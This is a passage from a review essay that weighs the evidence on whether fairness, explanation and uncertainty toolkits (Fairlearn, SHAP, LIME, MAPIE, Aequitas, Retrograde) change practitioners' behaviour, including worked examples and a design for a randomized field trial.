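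The novices said the conversation did more than the toolkit to make them aware of possible harms and of the limits of their own habits. When asked whether the toolkit had changed their perspective, one gave more credit to the discussion as a whole and said they would have missed some harms without the interviewer's questions. Comments like this probably refer in part to the questions at the end, so they don't explain why novices began measuring fairness in the second task. But they suggest that an hour or two with a well-informed colleague could achieve more than a toolkit.

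Separating these explanations would take more groups. Some novices could get only the lesson, some could get only the software and its documentation, and others could do both tasks with neither. Random assignment would then make it reasonable to attribute any difference to the toolkit.

The study's other comparison, between novices and people who already used a toolkit, is weaker. The experienced users were more critical and thought of more harms, but they had chosen to learn about fairness, often years earlier. Their interest may have led them to the toolkit, so the toolkit may not have caused the difference.

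Recruitment makes this problem worse. Balayn and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, social media and the toolkits' own Discord and Slack channels, where people who like a toolkit gather. One participant said "our choices" when explaining the thinking behind Fairlearn, so they may have helped build it. Participants were unpaid and typically took part to learn more about algorithmic harms or to help science. Eight of the 30 worked only in research.

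A developer indifferent to fairness might respond less to the same tutorial. But the recruitment strengthens the finding that participants seldom thought about fairness until someone brought it up, since ordinary developers are unlikely to think about it more often than people willing to give up two hours for a study like this.

Several student theses from Delft cover similar ground, but they belong to the same project as the 2023 paper and add no separate evidence that toolkits change practice. One of them, *Surfacing Differences in Practices When Building Fair Machine Learning Systems* (Noritsyna, 2022), lists Balayn, Yang and Gadiraju among its supervisors, three of the four people who wrote the 2023 paper. That paper thanks Noritsyna and three other students for helping with its interviews.

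### What a session in a notebook leaves out

These studies document the first two of the five levels of change. The Delft novices became aware of fairness metrics and, with help, used them or described how they would use them. Richardson and colleagues observed only simulated decisions. A single session can't establish a routine, because the researcher sets the time, supplies the toolkit and gives the participant a reason to open it.

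The sessions also removed most of the obstacles that practitioners describe at work. The notebooks contained patients' race and sex, the code was ready, participants had time set aside, and no product manager was pressing them to release the model. Participants in the Delft study often said that they could make harms visible in their own projects but that whoever had requested the model would have the final say on deploying it. The researchers left that person out of the exercise to compare participants fairly, and they acknowledge that studies of practitioners' own projects are still needed.

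The sessions may have made the toolkits look worse than they are, because the novices had no time to explore beyond the tutorial and didn't see Fairlearn's warnings about harms. A few weeks with the documentation might have made them more critical. Balayn and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, because they found no difference linked to how long participants had used toolkits. But with so few participants, a modest benefit would be easy to miss.

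The researchers could easily have followed up six months later by asking the ten novices whether they had run a fairness check on a model of their own, and by requesting the code.

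## What people do with explanation and uncertainty tools

The Delft novices began measuring fairness only after a lesson on it. Data scientists have their own reason to use explanation tools, which may show them why a model makes mistakes and don't require data on race or sex. Interviews suggest that many use them, mostly to check their own models. But when researchers test people's understanding of these tools, many misread the output. There is very little evidence about the use of uncertainty tools.

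### How SHAP and LIME score one applicant

A small example shows how SHAP and LIME can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a lender's model has only two inputs: whether an applicant's income is low or high, and whether the applicant has missed a payment. Of all applicants, 80% have a low income and 20% have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated. The model predicts these chances of repayment:

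| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 20% | 70% |
| No missed payment | 50% | 75% |

The average prediction over all applicants is 50%. An applicant with a low income and a missed payment gets 20%, so SHAP divides the 30-point gap between those two inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, averaging the prediction over the inputs it hasn't yet added.

- If the missed payment comes first, the prediction falls from 50% to 30%, the average for people who have missed a payment. Adding the low income takes it down to 20%. The missed payment accounts for 20 points and income for 10.
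- If income comes first, the prediction falls from 50% to 44%, and the missed payment then takes it to 20%. Income accounts for 6 points and the missed payment for 24.

SHAP averages the two orders, which gives −22 points for the missed payment and −8 for income. Two inputs have only four combinations, but the number doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20, so the software usually uses shortcuts.

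LIME looks at altered copies of the applicant instead. One copy has a high income (70%), one has no missed payment (50%), and one has both changes (75%). If LIME gives almost no weight to the last copy, because it differs most from the applicant, it arrives at this formula:

predicted repayment = 20% + 50 points if income is high + 30 points if there is no missed payment

LIME therefore ranks income first, while SHAP ranks the missed payment first. Both describe the same model correctly. Most applicants have a low income, so it hardly distinguishes this applicant from the average, and SHAP gives it a small score. But a higher income would raise this applicant's prediction more than a clean payment record would. An analyst asking why the applicant scored below average needs SHAP's ranking, and an applicant asking what would help most needs LIME's. LIME's formula holds only near the original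 case, so it gives 100% for the copy with both changes, while the model gives 75%.

Some disagreements have less meaningful causes. LIME usually creates its copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different scores. SHAP's scores depend on how a developer prepared the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into bands can change the scores enough for a dishonest developer to hide discrimination.

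### Engineers as the main users

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organizations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organizations used them. The most common technique was scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output, usually with Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP. Engineers were the most common users, mainly to check a model before release. The people a model was used to assess seldom saw an explanation.

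One organization helped banks explain their credit models. Before a model launched, a bank's risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values to see whether it relied on the same inputs a person would. This review is a routine, the third of the five levels, but Bhatt and colleagues don't report whether any model ever failed it.

Another organization was building software to recognize drivers' facial expressions. Its model for detecting raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The organization dealt with such problems partly by training separate models for signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then combining them with a simple model that was easy to interpret. This comes close to a case of explanations changing a decision, although the engineers used heatmaps of images, not SHAP or LIME.

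Most of the organizations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance on responsible AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than other organizations. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led the interviews with the first group. Even in this sample, one scientist said senior managers had marketed explainability strongly, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes "simply became a checkbox".

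### Charts that data scientists could not explain

A pre-launch review is useful only if the reviewers can read the charts. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could do this in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced at work, then planted similar problems in 1994 census data, which a model used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year.

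Eleven people at a large technology company explored the data and the model in a notebook. Five used SHAP, and the other six used InterpretML, a Microsoft toolkit, to look at a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can see the whole model as a set of charts.

In one of the planted problems, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at exactly 38. Only four of the 11 participants found this suspicious. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education, and one noticed that the data had several names for the same kind of job.

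On average, participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten participants questioned whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, but the researchers had asked them about that directly. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for deployment. Few people in either group voiced suspicion. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model's readiness above the midpoint of the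 scale.

At most 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis on a chart measured. About half did not understand it at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Some participants may have understood more than they wrote, because between 23% and 48%, depending on the chart, only repeated the axis label, which is an easy way to answer a question in a 44-minute survey.

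The deployment ratings are harder to interpret because no group judged the model without charts. Some participants said they relied on the accuracy figures and their own experience, so they might have approved the model anyway. Nonsensical charts did not stop people from approving the model, but the survey can't show that the charts made them approve it.

In one study, InterpretML users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. Three of the researchers, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, also helped create InterpretML, so an independent comparison would be useful.

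Other explanation tools may be easier to use. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), researchers asked ten practitioners to use a different tool, and most used it successfully despite struggling with some background concepts. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need a well-designed tutorial. But Kaur and colleagues had also provided a tutorial, which covered the details that most of their participants missed.

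### Different mistakes by novices and experts

In the 2020 survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. This suggests that experience reduces over-trust, though a newer study indicates that experts may also distrust a tool when it is right.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave SHAP and data on Titanic passengers to 12 experts and 11 novices. The novices built their understanding of the data around the SHAP charts and seldom checked it another way. The experts started from their own hypotheses, looked at a few charts, and often wrote their own code instead. When the charts revealed a possible fault in the data or the model, several experts blamed SHAP and saw this as another reason to ignore the charts. Only two recognized that SHAP was helping them find a problem.

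Novices correctly answered 81% of the questions about the data and the model, and experts answered 74% correctly. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to the groups' styles of work, but the groups were so small that it could easily be chance. The participants were all between 21 and 30, and the researchers classified them as novices or experts mainly by their scores on an AI literacy test, so a senior risk analyst at a bank might behave differently from either group.

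### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Many data scientists run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

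The data scientists did not mind if LIME and SHAP gave different scores, because they knew that the two measure different things. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest compares the top *k* inputs in two explanations:

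feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-*k* lists / *k*

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only inputs in the same position in both lists. Suppose LIME's top three are income, debt and age, and SHAP's are debt, income and savings. Feature agreement is then two-thirds, and rank agreement is zero.

The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On the COMPAS data about defendants, the methods agreed more on which inputs mattered than on their order. But that dataset has only seven inputs, so any two top-five lists must share at least three.

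In an online study, Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction. When the explanations disagreed, people favored SHAP, choosing it 67% of the time. Of the reasons they gave, a third concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

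The paper also reports that, of the 14 people who said they met disagreements between explanations at work, 12 (86%) relied on arbitrary rules or offered no way to resolve them. Seven had a personal rule, such as using their favorite method, and five had no answer. The other two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation reflects the model.

A personal rule for choosing an explanation method may be harmless if it leads people to one that suits their data. Choosing by intuition is riskier when the aim is to find faults. If a model relies on something absurd, a correct explanation will look absurd too, and an analyst who discards it for a more sensible one will miss the fault. The organization that worked with banks found that LIME gave unexpected, counterintuitive explanations. LIME may well have been wrong, because it relies on random sampling, but a clash with intuition isn't enough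 to show that.

Preferences also vary with the task. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten software experts rated explanations of a model that processes text. They rated LIME slightly more trustworthy and SHAP slightly more informative, but with only ten raters, neither difference is strong evidence of a preference.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Practitioners would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

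### Faults that explanations have exposed

A recent interview study confirms that practitioners use SHAP and LIME at work, though perhaps less than its summaries suggest. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 people at 11 companies, nine of them German, and they write that practitioners frequently use SHAP and LIME. In the results, however, five people mention SHAP or Shapley values and only one mentions LIME. A table lists "no standard practices" for eight of the 14, including two who mention SHAP elsewhere.

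The people who used these methods adapted the results to their audience. They might show SHAP values to technical colleagues and use plots, simple rules or a custom dashboard for everyone else. Three said explanations help with debugging or with understanding a model's decisions, but the paper does not describe a particular fault that anyone fixed. The most common complaint, from ten of the 14, was that models are hard to explain to people without a technical background.

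Other studies found similar dissatisfaction. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts in language technology. Eight had used SHAP and seven LIME, but only four said their explanation methods met their goals. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a working tool for cybersecurity analysts that used SHAP and LIME to highlight the words in a program's code that had influenced a model's classification of it. The analysts struggled to understand the highlighting.

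SHAP exposed a serious fault in the first version of *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a research dataset for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks on water systems. The accuracy figures had not revealed the fault, but SHAP showed that 99.7% of the total importance came from the columns that defined the labels and from copies of those columns. The model had learned the labeling rule instead of how to recognize bad water. The researchers concluded that labels must not depend on a model's inputs, and the benchmark now has tasks that account for such leaks. A lender would have the same problem if its data included calls from debt collectors, which happen only after a borrower has fallen behind.

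That fault was easy to see once someone looked, because a few columns accounted for nearly everything. Subtler faults may be harder to find. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often help people confirm a misleading pattern they already suspect, but seem to work poorly when nobody knows what to look for.

People may not reach a clear decision even when an explanation reveals a fault in a model. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a model on pictures in which every dog appeared in front of a bamboo forest and every bird in front of the sky. The explanations correctly highlighted the backgrounds, but the people who saw them disagreed widely about whether to recommend the model.

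None of these studies documents a company that rejected a model because of SHAP or LIME. Such cases could still be fairly common, since an engineer who drops a leaking column before release is doing routine work and has little reason to publish it. A company's task records or code history would be more likely to show these cases than its press releases.

### Why SHAP spread further than the fairness toolkits

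SHAP is downloaded far more often than the fairness toolkits, and its regular appearance in interviews suggests that practitioners do use it more, though by a smaller margin than the download counts imply. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) compares GitHub stars for ten explanation methods and puts SHAP and LIME at the top, but it does not include fairness tools. Asking the same practitioners how often they use each kind of tool would give a better comparison.

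The need to debug probably explains part of the difference. A leaking column will make the lender's model fail in use, and the engineer will be held responsible. A gap in approval rates harms applicants, but it may not affect any number the engineer's manager looks at. Most of the data scientists in Bhatt and colleagues' first group struggled to work out why their models performed poorly and hoped explanations would help.

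Debugging can't be the whole reason for SHAP's popularity, because AI Explainability 360 contains both SHAP and LIME and has very few downloads. SHAP's spread hasn't extended to explanation toolkits in general. Convenience may be part of the reason, since SHAP is a single package that produces a chart in a few lines of code, and users don't have to choose among competing definitions. Popularity also seems to reinforce itself. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

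Some people may want an explanation mainly so they can show that they have one. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) reviewed 187 papers that applied AI to practical problems and found that most models presented as explainable came with no evaluation of the explanation method. A SHAP chart can make a paper or slide look thorough even if nobody learned anything from it. Four of Habiba and colleagues' interviewees also cited legal or regulatory requirements as a reason for explaining their models.

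Repository mining could help separate these motives. If developers use SHAP for debugging, their projects should drop or repair inputs soon after the first SHAP call, and more often than similar projects without SHAP.

### Calibration and prediction intervals

A model's probabilities are well calibrated if events it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Suppose the lender's model gives 200 borrowers a 90% chance of repaying. If only 150 of them repay (75%) instead of about 180, the model is overconfident, and the lender can correct this by treating a score of 90% as 75%. The ranking of borrowers stays the same, but those 200 would no longer pass a cutoff of 80%.

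The range that an uncertainty tool returns for an amount is called a prediction interval. MAPIE, an open-source Python library that its developers describe in *MAPIE* (2022), calculates such intervals with a method called conformal prediction. To get intervals that contain 90% of its losses on defaulted loans, a lender using the simplest form of the method would do the following:

1. Set aside 99 past defaults that the model did not train on, and calculate how far off the model's predicted loss was for each.
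2. Sort the errors by size, ignoring their direction, and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is $2,400.
3. Add and subtract that amount for each new loan. A predicted loss of $5,000 becomes a range of $2,600 to $7,400.

The method works because the error on a new loan is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 old errors, ranked from smallest to largest. In 90 of those positions, the new error is no larger than the 90th old error. This holds for any model, though a worse model has wider ranges. But it requires the new loans to resemble the old ones, so the ranges may be too narrow when a recession begins.

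The 90% is also an average over all loans. If 80% of defaulted loans belong to group A and 20% to group B, ranges that cover 95% of A's losses and only 70% of B's would still average 90%. The lender would have to check each group separately, as it would with a fairness metric.

The second step is easy to get slightly wrong in code. *A level is not a rank* (2026) audits how ten released libraries convert a percentage into a position in the list. A mistake of one position matters most when there are few past cases. With 19 past cases, the correct choice is the 18th error in the list, and taking the 17th would lower coverage from 90% to 85%.

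### Almost no studies of uncertainty tools in use

Researchers have published almost no studies of practitioners using UQ360, MAPIE or similar libraries. There seems to be no equivalent of Kaur and colleagues' study, in which researchers gave people a tool and a flawed model, or of the repository studies of fairness toolkits. It is therefore unclear whether a typical data scientist can interpret a prediction interval from one of these libraries, or how a typical team responds when the interval is wide.

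The clearest real application is from journalism. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) mentions that the Washington Post used conformal prediction to estimate the votes still outstanding for each party in the 2020 US presidential election. This shows that the method was practical enough for a newsroom on a deadline. It is not evidence for either toolkit, because MAPIE was developed and UQ360 was released in 2021, after the election.

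Other sources describe the software more than its users. *pyconformal* (2026), a paper on a newer library, calls MAPIE the most widely used Python package for conformal prediction, but the comparison covers only a handful of specialist packages. It also notes that Fortuna, another uncertainty library, is no longer maintained. *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (2022) names technical complexity as a barrier to using uncertainty methods and welcomes UQ360's advice on communicating the results. Ghosh and colleagues also provided an interactive website and teaching materials with the toolkit. These resources might lower the barrier, but their existence doesn't show that anyone overcame it.

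Some of the gap may come from what researchers choose to study. Deng and colleagues list fairness, explainability, privacy and safety among the topics their review of 161 studies aimed to cover, but they do not list uncertainty. Researchers in forecasting or engineering might also not think of prediction intervals as part of responsible AI.

UQ360's makers hoped it would make measuring and communicating uncertainty common practice, but there is no good evidence that it has. Practitioners may be doing this without the toolkit. Insurers and weather forecasters worked with ranges and probabilities long before these toolkits existed. The popular library scikit-learn has its own calibration functions, and a programmer can write the three steps above in a few lines of ordinary code. A search for UQ360 imports would miss all of this, just as searches for toolkit imports miss home-made fairness checks.

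## Experiments that test for a causal effect

The Delft novices began measuring fairness after a tutorial, but the study had no comparison group to show what they would have done without the toolkit. In an experiment, researchers can create one by giving a toolkit to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed. Their review doesn't cover later trials or any that used only students.

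### How researchers usually evaluate the tools

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Ten of the tools were software toolkits, and the rest included workshop guides and templates for documenting data. The most common methods were workshops (nine publications), worked examples (seven) and follow-up surveys (seven). Most evaluations tested whether people could use a tool, typically with a few participants in a lab. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly, and at least three of those were about workshop guides, not software. Berman and colleagues picked the tools for variety, so these counts can't be used to estimate rates for the whole field.

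The evaluations also tended to study people working alone. In one, researchers told participants that they were deciding for their team and gave them a teammate's analysis to read. Participants didn't have to argue with the teammate, or with a manager who wanted to release the model.

Berman and colleagues look to education for a better approach. Teaching methods are also hard to evaluate, since pupils change classes and teachers go on strike, but the US Department of Education has a What Works Clearinghouse that judges studies of them against common standards. Berman and colleagues suggest that evaluators of responsible AI tools start by writing down a theory of change, a chain of if-then statements about how the tool should work. For the lender, the theory might be that if the analyst runs the toolkit on each new model, if the analyst sees a gap as a problem, and if a manager agrees to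 act, then error rates will become more equal. Researchers can measure each step separately, so even a trial that finds no effect could show which step failed.

They also distinguish effectiveness from efficacy, which means only that a tool can work under ideal conditions. The experiments that come closest to testing a toolkit all measure efficacy.

### Better data, reminders and technical advice

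The largest of these experiments, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), did not involve a toolkit. About 400 people built models to predict math skills from the kind of information on a job application. About 80% were in a university machine-learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Participants applied their models to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also compared predictions for pairs of people who were identical except for gender.

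Cowgill and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups:

- The control group got training data from an unrepresentative sample, biased against women.
- Another group got representative data.
- A third got the biased data and a reminder that it might be biased.
- The last got the biased data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. People with better data also worked longer and responded more to incentives, and this extra effort accounted for about a third of the benefit of better data.

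The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Suppose the models underestimate women's scores by 10 points on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes people more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the average squared error drops to 325, but the models still underestimate women's scores by 10 points on average.

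People who understood the technical advice reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their models were worse than those of people who got only the reminder. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main one because the experiment randomized who received the advice, but not who understood it. The people who understood it may have been better programmers who would have built less biased models anyway.

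The four-page summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size in each group. In the trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) named prediction accuracy as the main outcome and left blank the smallest effect they expected to be able to detect. That makes it hard to tell whether the reminder had no effect on bias or one too small to detect. Classmates could also have shared advice across groups, although the researchers adapted the design to limit this.

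### Fairness notices while people code

In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a toolkit, an open-source add-on for data-science notebooks called Retrograde. It tracks what a person does with the data and displays notices about possible problems, but doesn't correct them. The notices cover, for example, columns that record race or gender, columns that could stand in for them, and error rates that differ between groups.

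Harrison and colleagues paid 51 data scientists $80 each to spend about two hours building a model to approve or reject loans. They randomly assigned 17 to see no notices, 17 to see them throughout the task, and 17 to see them only near the end, when choosing a final model. The instructions did not mention fairness. The researchers invented the data so that 60% of past white applicants had received loans but only 13% of Black applicants had.

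| Result | No notices | Notices throughout | Notices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender in the final model | 12 of 17 | 5 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Used ZIP code in the final model | 9 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Dropped rows with missing data | 15 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Average gap in F1 between racial groups | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Average gap in false-positive rate between racial groups | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
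| Average F1 overall | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the true-positive rate. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest F1 scores among the racial groups.

The researchers made no statistical comparisons between the groups because the groups were so small. The two largest differences are still hard to attribute to chance. If the notices had no effect, a split as uneven as 12 against 5 would occur about 4% of the time. The F1 gap was 0.14 smaller with notices throughout, with an approximate 95% range of 0.06 to 0.22 based on the standard deviations in the paper. But these are the largest differences among many measures, and other measures barely changed.

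A smaller F1 gap also doesn't mean that more Black applicants got loans. The models were trained on past approvals, so a model that copied those decisions perfectly would have an F1 score of 1 for every group, with no gap. It would still approve 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants.

The timing of the notices seemed to affect which inputs people chose. People who saw the notices at the end could have gone back and removed race and gender, but most did not. One said they hadn't fully taken the notices into account because "they only popped up at the end". The notices also made people more doubtful about deploying their model. Of those who saw none, 47% said they would be uncomfortable doing so, compared with 65% of those who saw them throughout and 76% of those who saw them at the end.

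Perhaps the most useful finding is that none of the 34 people without early notices calculated error rates by race or gender on their own, although both columns were in the data and the task was lending. In that setting, software that automatically calculates these rates gives people information they would not otherwise have had.

### A small trial of Aequitas

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, tested the fairness toolkit Aequitas. Twelve data scientists with at least five years' experience each built two models on separate days, one predicting credit risk and the other income. Everyone worked without help on the first day. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned six people to use Aequitas and six to read a short passage about bias. They counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person followed, such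 as examining subgroups, comparing models and auditing for bias.

The Aequitas users went from an average of 3.7 practices to 8.2, and those who read the passage went from 2.8 to 5.7. Dong and colleagues also measured the ratio of false discovery rates between the disadvantaged group and everyone else, where 1 means equality. The ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 with Aequitas, and from 2.05 to 1.65 with the passage, a change small enough to be chance. Accuracy fell from 61% to 58% with Aequitas. That could also be chance, but six people are too few to rule out a real loss.

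Everyone did the unaided task first, so these before-and-after changes have the same weakness as those in the Delft study. The fair comparison is between the two randomized groups. Aequitas users added 4.5 practices and readers added 2.8, but with six people in each group, the difference could still be due to chance.

The measures also favor the toolkit. Auditing for bias is one of the 12 practices, so anyone who used Aequitas as instructed gained a point. Aequitas can also display the false discovery rate, so participants could work directly on the metric the researchers later used to judge them. A toolkit is supposed to help in this way, but the result may not carry over to other metrics. Even with Aequitas, only two of the six participants used a fairness-aware training method, and none adjusted the model's outputs afterwards.

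The toolkit also raised users' ratings of mental demand, from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale up to 7. Dong and colleagues switched off the notebook's AI features, so their results apply to people writing their own code. An AI assistant might compare groups without being asked, or it might write a data-cleaning step that nobody checks, and this trial can't show which is more likely.

### A code of ethics and hypothetical choices

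McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the general code of ethics of a professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 difficult situations at an imaginary company. About half saw a short version of the code and were told to follow it. The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

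One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid cars' real emissions during tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics (43%) chose to build the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%). None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards chose to build it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that vivid cases may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. However, students who follow the news may also differ from other students in other ways.

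The study can't rule out a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 27 percentage points. The researchers also told the comparison group that the company was built on strong ethical standards, so the study compares a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics.

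### What carries over to a full toolkit

The experiments mostly tested one piece of a toolkit at a time, and the researchers delivered it to people already working on the task. Retrograde's notices appeared automatically, for example, whereas an analyst has to call Fairlearn. The results are therefore better evidence of what people do once they see a fairness result than of whether they would look for one.

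Subject to that limit, the Retrograde trial is fair evidence that measurements can change what people build. Many teams use a toolkit only after training a model, so they most resemble the trial group that saw notices at the end. In that group, the F1 gap was smaller than in the group without notices, but nearly as many people used race or gender. A toolkit used this late may help a team choose between finished models without making it reconsider its data. That would be a serious weakness if Cowgill and colleagues are right that data causes most of the bias.

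The trial's result on technical advice is also relevant to mitigation. A library with a dozen correction methods depends on users to understand and apply them, and most of the programmers in the trial did not follow advice that covered only one kind of problem. The parallel is loose, though, because a library, unlike a paper, supplies working code.

None of these trials tested whether people keep using a tool or can persuade anyone else to act. Every participant decided alone what to submit. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) describes an experiment on the people being persuaded, in which participants play managers who read different arguments about bias and then decide whether to adopt AI for hiring or lending. Researchers could adapt it by giving the managers a toolkit's report in place of the arguments.

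### A field trial with working teams

A trial could randomly assign teams that build models about people to one of three groups. The first would get a toolkit and training. The second would get the same, plus a required review in which someone with the power to delay a release reads the results and records a decision. The third would work as usual. Comparing the first two groups would show what the review adds to the toolkit. Testing whether the review works as well alone would require a fourth group with a review but no toolkit.

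The first outcome would be the number of changed decisions. Every team could hand over the model it first proposes to release and the one it finally releases. Researchers who don't know which group the team is in would run the same checks on both, and count a decision as changed if the team had narrowed a gap by a set amount or withdrawn the model. Counting changes from meeting notes would bias the comparison, because teams with a toolkit will write more about fairness. The second outcome would be the error gap in live use a year later, on a metric chosen in advance.

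For changed decisions, a standard formula gives the number of teams needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of teams that change a decision in the two groups being compared:

teams per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 10% of ordinary teams would change a decision during the trial, and the toolkit raises that share to 30%. The trial then needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or 59 teams per group. The 7.84 reflects an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 10% is a guess, but in the 2018 survey about a fifth of respondents worked on teams that had ever tried to fix a fairness problem.

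For error gaps, the number is 15.7 × (standard deviation / expected reduction)². The estimates below use the standard deviation of 0.14 from the group without notices in Harrison and colleagues' study.

| Effect to detect | Teams per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit raises changed decisions from 10% to 30% | 59 | 177 |
| Toolkit raises changed decisions from 10% to 20% | 196 | 588 |
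| Review raises changed decisions from 30% to 50% | 91 | 273 |
| Toolkit cuts the F1 gap by 0.10 | 31 | 93 |
| Toolkit cuts the F1 gap by 0.05 | 123 | 369 |

The last two rows probably underestimate the number of teams needed. Harrison and colleagues' participants all worked on the same data, while real teams build different models, so their gaps probably vary more. Doubling the standard deviation would quadruple the number of teams needed. Measuring each team's gap before the trial would reduce that number, by about half if the earlier and later gaps have a correlation of 0.7.

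Spillover is a particular problem with free software because teams in the comparison group can download it themselves. If a fifth of them did, and benefited as much as the teams assigned the toolkit, the comparison group's share of changed decisions would rise from 10% to 14%, and the trial would need about 102 teams per group instead of 59. Researchers should record who uses the toolkit but still analyze teams by their assigned group, since the teams that seek it out are probably the most motivated.

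Assigning whole departments would reduce spillover but require more teams, because teams in one department resemble each other and each adds less information. With five teams per department and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of teams needed per group grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, from 59 to 83. If reorganizations then remove a fifth of the teams, the trial has to start with 104 per group, or 312 in all. Few companies are likely to have that many suitable teams, so several companies would have to take part.

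Teams that know they are being watched may also behave differently. If the comparison teams learn that the study is about fairness, they may start checking for it, which would hide some of the toolkit's effect. If the toolkit teams try harder because researchers are watching, the effect will look too large. Researchers could reduce these problems by describing the study to everyone as research on model quality, relying on records the company already keeps, and continuing the trial until the novelty wears off. In the group with a required review, though, being watched is part of what the trial tests.

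Researchers would also need a plan for serious problems they find in the comparison group. If their checks show that a lender is wrongly rejecting many creditworthy women, they would have to tell the company immediately, and that team could no longer serve as an untouched comparison.

A company that already plans to introduce a toolkit could run a smaller version with little extra effort. It could randomly choose which teams get the toolkit this year and which get it next year, then compare the two groups before the second group gets it. With 30 teams in each group and no spillover between them, the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in changed decisions from 10% to 40%.

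## Audits, legal duties and toolkits as proof of compliance

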